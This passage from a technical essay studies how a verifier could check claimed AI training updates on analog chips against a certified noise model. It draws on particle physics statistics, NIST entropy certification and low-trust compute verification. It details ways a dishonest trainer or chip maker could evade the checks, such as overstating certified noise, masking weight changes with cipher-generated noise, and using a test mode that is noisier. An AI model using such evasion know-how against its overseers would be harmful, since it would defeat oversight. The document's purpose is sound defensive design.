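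Tolerating errors in the noise model weakens the test less if the verifier can assume that the residuals are independent and follow bell curves whose centres may be slightly off. Kania and colleagues studied this case, measuring deviations by the total absolute shift over all the weights. Applied to the tile, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their results imply that the test can tolerate an average shift of up to about 0.002 standard deviations per weight without losing power, and still detect shifts of about 0.04. Above that, tolerating an average shift of $t$ raises the smallest detectable shift to about $\sqrt{t}$, so a test that tolerates 0.01 can detect shifts of about 0.1. When the tolerated shift approaches one standard deviation, testing is no easier than estimating the size of the deviation directly.

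The same paper applies the theory to a null distribution that scientists know only through an imperfect simulator. Particle physicists are in this position when they compare collisions with simulations of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. If the simulator's error $r$ is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations, the test loses no power. Above that level, the smallest detectable deviation grows with $\sqrt{r}$. A simulator accurate enough for a small experiment can therefore be too inaccurate for a large one.

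Help from someone who knows the distribution can reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala et al., 2026) describes earlier work by Herman and Rothblum, in which an untrusted prover knows the whole distribution and answers a verifier's questions. If the verifier keeps its random choices secret, it can check a claim about the distance from uniform with about $\sqrt{k}$ samples instead of nearly $k$. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) reduces the number to a constant for claims that two distributions are far apart, but an honest trainer needs to establish that they are close. In both cases the verifier has to draw samples itself, which it could do while calibrating the chip but not during training, where each update is a single sample that the trainer supplies.

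### Fitting unknown device parameters

Often the verifier knows the form of the noise model but not all its parameters, such as the average step at today's temperature. The null hypothesis is then composite, meaning that it contains a whole family of distributions:

$$H_0:\quad W_1 \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid W_0, d, s)\ \text{ for some } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters and $\Theta$ for their plausible values. Statisticians call these nuisance parameters because the verifier must account for them but isn't interested in their values. According to *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), they reduce the power of tests and are among the main limits on what particle physicists can discover.

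The verifier could estimate the parameters from the trainer's own update, but the fit would then hide some false claims. Suppose the trainer uses a learning rate 10% lower than it claims, and the verifier fits the average step to the resulting update. The fitted step is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, everything else agrees, and the signal falls from 54 to zero.

How much a fit absorbs depends on whether the falsehood resembles a change in the parameter. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across all the residuals, between the pattern that the falsehood causes and the pattern that a change in the parameter would cause. After the fit, a fraction

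$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

of the original signal remains. For the wrong learning rate, $\rho$ is 1 and nothing remains. In the earlier example of 64 training examples with equal and unrelated effects, replacing one of them has a correlation of only 1/8 with the total change. A test aimed at the missing example loses less than 1% of its signal when the verifier fits the average step.

The more parameters a verifier fits, the more of the trainer's deviation the fit absorbs. A verifier who fits a separate step size for every device to one update has as many parameters as data points, so the fit can match any result. With ten equal updates per device, the fit absorbs any deviation common to all ten. If the trainer skipped one of them, 95% of the signal remains, and if the trainer skipped five, 71% remains. If the learning rate was too low by the same amount in all ten, the test cannot detect it.

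Fitting the model to the data also changes the false alarm rate, because it makes the residuals smaller. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, fitting the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers the correct 1% threshold by more than a third, so a verifier who used the ordinary threshold would reject too few false claims. With simulator draws, the verifier can correct for this by refitting the parameters to every simulated update before ranking it. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (Key, 2021) presents tests that fit a simulator's parameters and check the fit on the same data while keeping the correct false alarm rate. These tests still can't detect a false claim if the fitted parameters can imitate its effects.

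Independent measurements can limit how far the fit may move. D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021), in *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, do this for particle collisions by multiplying two likelihoods:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta \mid \text{data}) \times \mathcal{L}(\theta \mid \text{auxiliary measurements}).$$

The second factor penalises parameter values that disagree with separate calibration data. When artificial data were generated with parameters different from the assumed ones, the part of the test meant to detect new effects shifted upwards, as if an effect were present. Fitting the parameters produced a second term that cancelled the shift and restored the expected distribution.

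For the analog tile, suppose auxiliary measurements determine the average step with an uncertainty of $\tau$, which follows a bell curve. The signal of a shortfall $f$ is then

$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/T + \tau^2}}.$$

For one update, a $\tau$ of 1% lowers the signal of a 10% shortfall from 54 to 9.8, and a $\tau$ of 0.1% lowers it to 47. Pooling updates reduces only the first term under the root, as in the table above.

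D'Agnolo and colleagues assume that the effect they are looking for is absent from the auxiliary data. For a verifier, this means the trainer must have no influence on the calibration measurements.

Composite hypotheses generally have no single most powerful test like the one the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives for simple hypotheses. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* that no test can have power against every possible alternative, and they recommend combining tests that rest on different assumptions. A verifier could do this by fitting the average step in one test and fixing it at the calibrated value in another.

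### How tolerated errors add up

A deviation that is harmless in one update can become large over a training run. If each update has a constant bias $b$ and independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, then after $T$ updates the total bias is $bT$ and the total noise has standard deviation $\sigma_1\sqrt{T}$. The bias exceeds the noise after $(\sigma_1/b)^2$ updates.

For example, suppose real upward pulses are 1% stronger than the noise model assumes and downward pulses 1% weaker. Each device receives an average of 0.1 pulses per update, half in each direction, and its step size does not depend on its weight. The unmodelled bias is 0.001 steps per update, and the cycle-to-cycle noise is about 0.095 steps.

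| Updates | Accumulated bias (steps) | Accumulated noise (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 30 |

With the default step of 0.001, a bias of 100 steps moves the weight by 0.1, a twelfth of its range. A test of the total movement in the claimed direction would miss this bias, because the excess in upward changes cancels the shortfall in downward ones.

Training can correct part of the bias because, as Wu and colleagues point out, later gradients respond to earlier programming errors. This helps the network's accuracy, but the verifier cannot assume that training will correct every bias, because the gradient provides little correction for weight changes that barely affect the loss.

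Yao and colleagues found that, on digital hardware, small permitted deviations do not naturally compound as they pass through a model's operators. Their result is for a single run of a trained model. A verifier who checks each training update from its measured starting weights allows the full tolerance again at every step, so a dishonest trainer could in principle exploit it repeatedly.

The verifier can reduce this problem by setting separate tolerances for single updates and for long stretches. Suppose temperature changes typically cause a 1% error in the average step, and the error takes a new random value every 100 updates. Over 10,000 updates there are 100 such values, so their average is typically 0.1%. The verifier could then allow several percent for one update but only a few tenths of a percent for the whole stretch. To justify the tighter limit, the verifier needs evidence that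 the error varies and is not a constant mistake in the model.

### Reference updates on the same chip

The most direct way to reduce shared errors is to measure them at the time of training. In a reference update, the verifier sends pulses of its own choice to the trainer's devices and records how far the weights move. It then compares the training update with the reference updates instead of with the simulator alone. With $m$ reference updates, the comparison is

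$$D = \frac{S}{\hat{S}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{S_r}{\hat{S}_r},$$

where $S$ is the measured total change in the training update, $S_r$ the measured total in reference update $r$, and each $\hat{S}$ the simulator's prediction. If the real average step is 1% smaller than assumed, all the ratios fall by 1% and the difference stays at zero. A learning rate 10% too low affects only the first ratio.

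Noise in the references raises the standard deviation of the comparison by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/m}$ if there are $m$ references, each as large as the training update. The signal from the 10% shortfall falls from 54 standard deviations to 38 with one reference and to 48 with four. This small loss is worth accepting because the references remove an error that could otherwise make the test unusable.

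With perfect readings, one reference pulse on each of the tile's 262,144 devices is enough to determine the average step to within 0.06%. With a single noisy reading of each weight before and after the pulse, the error would be about 13%. Using 100 pulses per device would reduce this error to 0.13%, but would also move the weights far enough to change their response.

That change matters because a reference is useful only near the weights where it was measured. In the earlier soft-bounds example, upward pulses had a third as much effect at a weight of 0.4 as at zero, so a reference update on a freshly reset tile cannot replace one on the trained weights. But measuring a reference on the trained weights changes them. If the verifier sends ten pulses up and ten down to every device, pulse-to-pulse noise leaves each weight about 1.3 steps from where it was, even if the average steps match perfectly.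 These twenty pulses cause as much random change and device wear as 200 training updates of the size in the example.

A reference taken an hour before the update misses any temperature change since then. The verifier can take one reference before the update and another equally long after it, so that their average cancels a steady trend, though not a brief disturbance between them. The chip must also process reference updates exactly as it processes training updates, which the verifier cannot assume if the trainer controls the hardware.

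### Control tiles

A control tile is a spare tile on the same chip that receives pulses chosen by the verifier throughout the run, so the verifier can track changes in the hardware without disturbing the trained weights. If the control tile's response falls by 1% during a warm afternoon, the verifier lowers its prediction for the training tiles by 1% too.

This helps only if the tiles' errors are closely related. Let the model error have standard deviation $\tau$ on every tile, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tiles. After the verifier subtracts the average error of $m$ control tiles, the variance of the remaining error is

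$$\tau^2(1-\rho)\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With one control tile, the subtraction reduces the error only if the correlation is above 0.5. If the correlation is 0.9, an error of 1% falls to 0.45% with one control tile and to 0.33% with ten. More control tiles cannot reduce it below 0.32%, because they don't measure errors specific to the training tile.

Physicists use a similar method when they measure the background in a control region, where they expect no new signal. D'Agnolo and colleagues note that extrapolating from the control region to the region of interest still requires simulations, which are imperfect. A verifier would also need a model to convert the control tile's response into a prediction for a tile with different weights, pulse counts and wear. Giving the control tile a pulse history similar to the other tile's would keep that conversion small, but would require a similar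 amount of hardware and energy.

### Robust statistics and tests of differences

Robust statistics limit how much a few badly modelled devices can affect a test. Suppose the change in one device on the tile differs from its predicted value by 100 standard deviations. The sum of squared residuals rises by 10,000, or nearly 14 of its own standard deviations, so the verifier rejects the update. If the verifier sums absolute residuals instead, the total rises by only about 0.3 of its own standard deviations.

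Kania and colleagues proved that this advantage is general. When the model is exact, both sums detect small shifts equally well, up to constants. But the sum of absolute values tolerates a total deviation about $N^{1/4}$ times larger (23 times for the tile) without losing that power. However, it offers little protection against an error that affects every device. The 1.8% error in the variance that shifts the sum of squares by 6.4 standard deviations still shifts the sum of absolute values by about 6.0.

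Liu and Briol build the tolerance into the null hypothesis. Their test accepts any distribution within a chosen distance of the model. In practice, it subtracts that distance from the usual test statistic and compares the result with the threshold. They also explain how to choose the distance so that a given share of the data can be arbitrarily wrong. If the verifier lets 1% of the devices behave arbitrarily, defects and extreme jumps no longer cause false alarms. But that 1% amounts to 2,621 weights on the tile, and the test cannot distinguish a defective device from a weight that the trainer changed.

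Tests of differences don't rely on absolute values. The verifier can check whether devices that should have changed more did so, for example by calculating the correlation between the claimed and measured changes. An error in the average step multiplies all the changes by the same factor and leaves the correlation unchanged. A skipped step or unrelated data would reduce it to about zero. A wrong learning rate also leaves the correlation unchanged, so the verifier needs a reference update for comparison to detect it.

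The separate tests for each declared training example work well for a similar reason. A 1% error in the average step changes the movement in each example's direction by 1%, while a missing example removes all the movement in its own direction. The missing example gives a signal of 67, as before, and the model error shifts the test by less than 0.7. The two would be much harder to tell apart in a test of the total change, because the missing example removes only 1.6% of the total.

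A systematic hardware error can still make an honest update look suspect. Losses along the wires weaken the pulses that reach devices far from the voltage source. If a training example mainly affects those devices, an honest update will look as though part of that example is missing. A control tile that receives the same pattern of pulses would show the same weakening, provided its wires and devices are similar enough.

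## Who certifies the noise model

Tolerances, reference updates and control tiles all limit the harm from errors in the noise model, but someone still has to decide how noisy the hardware is. Whoever sets the noise model's parameters also sets the acceptance region, because the verifier calculates the region from them. A dishonest trainer benefits if the model overstates the noise, and so does a chip maker whose customers want to pass verification.

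On the tile from the earlier examples, with disclosed pulse trains and perfect readings, device noise gives the total change a standard deviation of 0.185%. If the certified noise is $c$ times the real noise, a verifier who wants a false alarm rate of one in a million sets the threshold at $4.75c$ real standard deviations. The smallest shortfall that the test catches with 95% power is then

$$f_{\min} = (4.75\,c + 1.64) \times 0.185\%.$$

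| What the certificate overstates | Smallest shortfall caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| Device noise, by a factor of 2 | 2.1% |
| Device noise, by a factor of 3 | 2.9% |
| An error shared by all devices, by 5 percentage points | 6.2% |

A trainer gains fairly little if the noise model overstates the random noise of individual devices, because independent errors mostly cancel across the tile, but gains much more if it overstates a shared error. Suppose a chip maker certifies that temperature can shift the average step by up to 5%, when the real figure is close to zero. A trainer could then use a learning rate 5% below the declared one and fail only one test in a million.

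The verifier can sometimes detect overstated noise, because honest results then fit the model too well. If the certified device noise is twice the real noise, the sum of squared residuals from one honest update falls 271 standard deviations below its expected value. That figure assumes perfect readings. With one noisy reading of each device before 100 pulses and one after, the gap shrinks to 2.2 standard deviations.

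A shared error is harder to check because each update provides only one value of it. Ten updates at ten different temperatures, all within 0.2% of the prediction, would be strong evidence against a certified standard deviation of 5%. But if the certificate gives 5% only as an upper limit, close agreement doesn't contradict it.

A hostile verifier has the opposite incentive, to understate the noise. If it certified a noise level half that of the real device, the false alarm rate would rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 115, and honest trainers would soon appear to be cheating.

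### Possible certifiers

The chip maker knows the most about the devices. It can measure every chip during production, and it understands the physics well enough to explain an odd result. It also has a commercial reason to advertise low noise, so a verifier could compare the certified noise levels with the advertised ones. The main objection to having the chip maker certify the noise model is that trainers are its customers, and it loses nothing by overstating the noise.

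So far, developers have mostly vouched for their own noise models. IBM describes AIHWKit's device presets as "calibrated to real hardware data" and names no outside certifier. In Yao and colleagues' digital protocol, the model's owner also publishes the thresholds, but anyone with the same types of GPU can check them. Checking IBM's figures would require access to the analog chips.

The trainer has that access, and can recalibrate at any time without showing its equipment to outsiders. But it is also the party being tested, and it can mislead the verifier even if every number it reports is true. If the noise level varies by 10% from chip to chip, a trainer who measures ten chips and submits only the noisiest will overstate the average noise by about 15%. The trainer could also inflate the noise estimate by calibrating on a hot day. Its measurements could still be useful as a first draft for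 someone else to check.

An independent laboratory could have skilled staff, well-maintained instruments and no stake in the result. But if the trainer or chip maker selects the sample chips, the laboratory may measure them accurately and still describe hardware that the trainer never uses.

The verifier could avoid this by choosing chips at random from the trainer's data centre. If it measures 93 chips, it can be 95% confident that, for any one parameter, at least 95% of the trainer's chips have values between the lowest and highest measured. Measuring the chips that performed the disputed updates would give a narrower range. The trainer would object that the verifier may misreport the results or learn trade secrets. The trainer could guard against misreporting by watching the measurements and keeping a copy of every reading, but trade secrets are harder to protect.

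Rival states could calibrate together, each with its own instruments. Laboratories commonly compare two results $x_A$ and $x_B$ by calculating

$$E = \frac{|x_A - x_B|}{\sqrt{U_A^2 + U_B^2}},$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the stated uncertainties, normally at about 95% confidence. A value above 1 is a warning that something is wrong. If one state measures an average step of 0.001000 ± 0.000004 and the other 0.001012 ± 0.000006, $E$ is 1.7, and they need to find out why.

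One innocent explanation is that the first state's pulses changed the devices. The two states could send half the chips to one laboratory first and half to the other to reveal any effect of the order.

Joint calibration has the best balance of incentives if both states train models and check each other, because a state that overstates the noise gives its rival the same freedom to cheat. The balance fails if both want loose limits, or if only one of them uses the chips. If the two states disagree about the noise and the verifier accepts any update consistent with either side's parameters, a state can widen the acceptance region by reporting parameters that differ from its rival's.

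### What a certificate would need to contain

A single noise figure would leave too much open. The table lists the minimum contents of a useful certificate.

| Item | Contents | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Serial number, and measured device variation that would expose a swapped chip | The trainer calibrates a noisy chip and trains on a quiet one |
| Parameters | A value and uncertainty for each, their correlations, and the frequency of extreme steps | The verifier mistakes a calibration error for noise that averages out |
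| Operating conditions | Temperature, supply voltage, pulse height and length, delay before reading | The trainer blames an unusual result on the weather |
| Expiry and recalibration | A date, a maximum number of pulses per device, and events that end validity early | A model of fresh devices is applied to worn ones |
| Simulator | Exact version, settings, random number generator, GPU and software libraries | The same parameters give a different acceptance region |

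The certificate must state noise and uncertainty separately, because only the noise averages out over many pulses. Combining them into one spread would give the wrong tolerance for long stretches of training.

The certificate needs both an expiry date and a pulse limit, because devices age on the shelf as well as in use. A failed check on a control tile could make the certificate expire early.

IBM's *Changelog* for AIHWKit records several errors that affected the simulated noise, so the simulator version matters. Version 0.6.0, from May 2022, corrected the write noise on Nvidia GPUs, which had been wrong when the user set pulse-to-pulse variation to zero. Version 0.7.0, from January 2023, fixed an error that left out programming noise if the user did not also apply drift compensation. A verifier who hit this error when simulating how a checkpoint is written to a chip would have expected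 the chip to store every weight exactly.

Two months later, version 0.7.1 fixed the simulation of realistic reading and writing, which was broken for some tiles. Changes to default settings can also matter. In June 2021, version 0.4.0 switched one phase-change preset from refreshing its devices once per multiplication to once per mini-batch.

IBM also added a noise model for the HERMES chip in September 2024, one for CMO/HfOx memristors in May 2025, and a new method of drift compensation in February 2026. Developers have since removed a limit on the reset bias in the code for pulsed devices. IBM still labels the kit beta software and warns users about possible problems.

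When a new version of the noise model appears, the certifier can keep the old version, along with its errors, or adopt the new one, which may change the acceptance region halfway through a training run. A reasonable rule would be to fix the version for each run and publish a hash of that version's source code. Before approving an update, the certifier could simulate a standard set of training updates in both versions and compare the distributions.

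### How governments certify random number generators

Governments already certify one kind of physical noise. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and often get them from an entropy source, a component that turns an unpredictable process such as electrical noise into bits. The US rules are in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-90B.

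SP 800-90B measures unpredictability by min-entropy,

$$H = -\log_2 p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit. A bit that is zero 70% of the time has a min-entropy of 0.51 bits, because an attacker who always guesses zero is right 70% of the time.

A company that wants a certificate first documents how its noise source works, gives the conditions under which the source operates correctly, and states how much entropy it produces. The company provides at least a million raw samples, and also restarts the source 1,000 times and collects 1,000 samples after each restart to check that the source doesn't repeat itself. An accredited laboratory then applies statistical estimators to the data.

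The certified value cannot exceed the company's own claim or any of the statistical estimates. The source fails if the estimate from restart data is less than half the initial estimate. The limit on the certified value stops a company from gaining by inflating its claim, and a certifier of analog noise would need similar protection.

The laboratory's report goes to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Since November 2020, the program has required evidence of conformance to SP 800-90B where it applies, according to NIST's *Entropy Validations* (2016, last updated May 2026).

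The rules for evaluating physical noise sources are still changing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records an April 2026 recommendation that laboratories evaluate these sources under several operating conditions, which becomes a requirement after December 31, 2026. The latest guidance, from November 20, adds a section on environmental testing.

Operating conditions have been disputed for years. In Hill (2019), *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, a reviewer from the testing company UL warned that requiring the same entropy assessment across all expected conditions could endanger the whole program. A certificate for analog hardware could avoid this problem by giving the noise parameters as functions of temperature and voltage, but the laboratory would then have to take many more measurements.

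NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E3* is a real example of what such a system can record. It covers Cisco software that extracts randomness from small variations in a processor's timing. The certificate gives the software's version number, lists 68 tested operating environments by processor, and limits reuse to Cisco. One laboratory validated the software five times between October 2022 and May 2025. The public page gives no expiry date. For analog training, a list of chip types would not be enough, because two chips of the same type can have very different devices.

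#### Statistical tests and noise models

The evidence behind a certificate can vary widely in quality. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, described the justifications for entropy estimates as ranging from "extremely sketchy" to "extremely convincing". The weakest example amounted to a hunch that there must be some randomness somewhere, and the strongest used experiments to verify a model. NIST's Hall and Celi told laboratories that a company has to base its entropy claim on an analysis of the noise source, not just on the output of the standard estimators.

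Germany gives the noise model a more central role. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the US rules with AIS 20/31, the standards of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For a physical source, AIS 31 requires a stochastic model, which ideally gives a set of probability distributions that includes the true one. The developer has to support the model with arguments from the physical design and the scientific literature. SP 800-90B allows such a model but doesn't require one.

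Barker and colleagues explain that a test that sees only a source's output data can disprove a claim about its entropy but can't confirm it. The German process also gives the evaluator more than output data. The developer delivers prototypes and documentation to an accredited laboratory, and BSI or another certification authority then reviews the laboratory's report and can demand more evidence.

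*Observations on NIST SP 800-90B entropy estimators* (Aslan, Doğanaksoy and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the statistics can mislead. They used output from AES, a standard cipher, as a stand-in for perfectly random data. All ten estimators gave it high entropy estimates, averaging between 0.85 and 0.998 per bit in the binary data. But a cipher is deterministic, so anyone with the key can calculate every bit.

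A dishonest chip maker could use the same trick on an analog chip by making it add cipher-generated disturbances to the real device noise during every update. The laboratory would measure the larger spread and certify it. A trainer who controlled the cipher could later replace the disturbances with weight changes it chose, as long as they had the same statistics. The certificate would correctly describe the chip the laboratory measured, even though the trainer could control much of the certified noise.

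Aslan and colleagues also tested the estimators on biased bits with a true min-entropy of about 0.51. Two estimators averaged about 0.77, which is 50% too high, but this does little harm because the rules use the lowest estimate. The lowest average was 0.32, which is 37% too low. The designer of a random number generator can compensate by collecting 1.6 times as many bits. An analog trainer can't compensate this way, and if a laboratory understated the device noise by 37%, the false alarm rate in the tile example would rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 700.

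A random number generator needs only a safe lower limit on its unpredictability, but a test of analog training needs the whole noise distribution, including its tails, and errors in either direction cause problems. SP 800-90B also requires the noise source to be stationary, meaning that its distribution must not change over time, whereas the response of an analog memory device changes with the weight it stores and with wear.

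Two other parts of the system would work well for analog hardware. Certified generators run health tests while operating to detect failures caused by ageing, manufacturing defects or changes in the environment, and AIS 31 requires the developer to tailor the online test to the noise model. Control tiles could do the same job on an analog chip. Developers also test a generator's deterministic parts on inputs with known outputs. A certificate for an analog noise model could include simulator inputs, seeds and expected outputs, so anyone could check that their copy of the simulator works as certified.

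#### Trust in the applicant

The testing approach in SP 800-90B (Sönmez Turan and colleagues) assumes a "good-faith effort" by the developer, so it is poorly suited to an applicant who intends to cheat. A company may let a laboratory collect the data, collect it under the laboratory's supervision, or collect it alone beforehand and sign a statement that it followed the documented procedure. For analog training, a signed statement from the trainer would add little to the claim under test.

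Access to the raw noise is another weak point. A developer may limit it to a test mode that is switched off in normal use, if it explains why this should not substantially alter the source's behaviour. A hostile manufacturer could build a chip that is noisier in test mode. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A verifier of analog training should therefore calibrate with pulses that the chip can't distinguish from ordinary training.

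### Accredited laboratories and foundry models

Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific assessments, according to the international definition given in *Validation Scope for Entropy Sources* (Moore and Celi, 2021). The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program accredits the US laboratories that test entropy sources.

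The general standard for such laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. It covers staff, equipment, record-keeping and impartiality, and requires laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Calibration results must be traceable to recognised reference standards through an unbroken chain of comparisons. This is straightforward for conductance because national laboratories maintain standards of electrical resistance.

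A memory device's response to a pulse is much harder to tie to a reference. Laboratories often check one another by measuring the same object in turn and comparing results. An analog chip would change between measurements because its conductances drift and each laboratory's pulses wear the devices. Laboratories could instead each measure a large random sample from one production batch and compare the distributions of responses.

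ISO/IEC 17025 also doesn't set an expiry date for calibrations. Under the 2017 edition, a calibration certificate may not include a recommendation on when to recalibrate unless the customer has agreed to it. An agreement on analog training would have to set its own rule for when a calibration expires.

Accreditation covers the laboratory's work, so it can't show that the chip tested matches the chips in the data centre. Commercial pressure is also a concern. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* advertises entropy assessments by its accredited US laboratory, and in such a market the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the laboratory. For analog chips, it would be better if the verifier chose the laboratory and the samples, and both sides shared the cost.

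Chip foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, have long worked with statistical device models. A foundry gives designers a process design kit, which contains equations that model its transistors and other components, with parameters fitted to measurements of test wafers. Designers use these models to predict whether a circuit will work before they pay to have it made.

The models usually separate variation between chips from mismatch between neighbouring devices on one chip. An analog certificate would need to do the same. The models also often include "corners", which describe components near the limits of what the foundry will ship. The foundry measures small test structures on production wafers to check that production stays within those limits. A maker of analog memory could similarly measure pulse responses to check whether a certified model still describes current production.

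Foundry models work well because the foundry and the designer both want functioning chips. The foundry has some reason to set wide limits, since it then discards fewer wafers, and the designer can compensate with extra safety margin. In verification, the same wide limits would give a dishonest trainer more room to cheat. The verifier has no contract with the foundry and might need its permission even to see the parameters, which foundries usually treat as confidential.

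### When the parties don't trust each other's hardware

Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI start from much less trust than any of these precedents. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. Their reproducibility check would probably need separate trusted clusters, and they list building small ones that both sides can secure as a task for future research. They expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until such research makes substantial progress.

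*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid the need for mutually trusted chips. It assumes that in the worst case a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. Under that assumption, certification by a chip maker or accredited laboratory from the trainer's own country is no more reliable than the trainer's word.

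In this design, devices on the data centre's network record hashes of the traffic. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the trainer has to produce the data behind them inside a sealed environment. Each side reruns the declared computation on a computer it trusts, and the environment releases a verdict only if the two computers agree. Both sides need to inspect only simple physical components, such as optical fibre splitters, which contain no logic.

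Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever prove to each other that a complex chip is free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change by altering the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Such a change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Analog memory would probably be at least as hard to inspect, since small differences in its material are normal.

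Part of a noise-model test would fit this design well. The test is digital, so each side's computer could run the same simulator with the same parameters and seeds, and both should get the same result. But neither computer can recompute the parameters, because they come from measurements of a physical chip. Digital re-execution doesn't have this problem, because each side can build its own trusted computer and compare exact results.

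Both sides would therefore need physical access to the analog chips. Cankaya suggests making the optical components easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. Operators could design analog tiles or boards to be easy to swap too. The verifier could then seize a random sample during a run, but each removal would interrupt training. It would also expose the weights unless the trainer could erase them first.

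Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a fault, and good parameters would not change that. A cheater can blame a malfunction, but a verifier who treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

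For analog training, such trials could certify the whole test as well as the parameters. Both states would supervise honest runs on randomly chosen chips and count the rejections. If none of 3,000 independent honest updates were rejected, the states could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1%. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million updates without a rejection. A thousand tiles would produce these in 3,000 training steps, but updates made under the same conditions have correlated errors, so the trials would have to cover many chips, temperatures and stages of wear.

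The states could also plant false claims among the honest ones without telling the people who run the test. The share the test caught would directly measure its power, at least against the kinds of cheating the planners had thought of.
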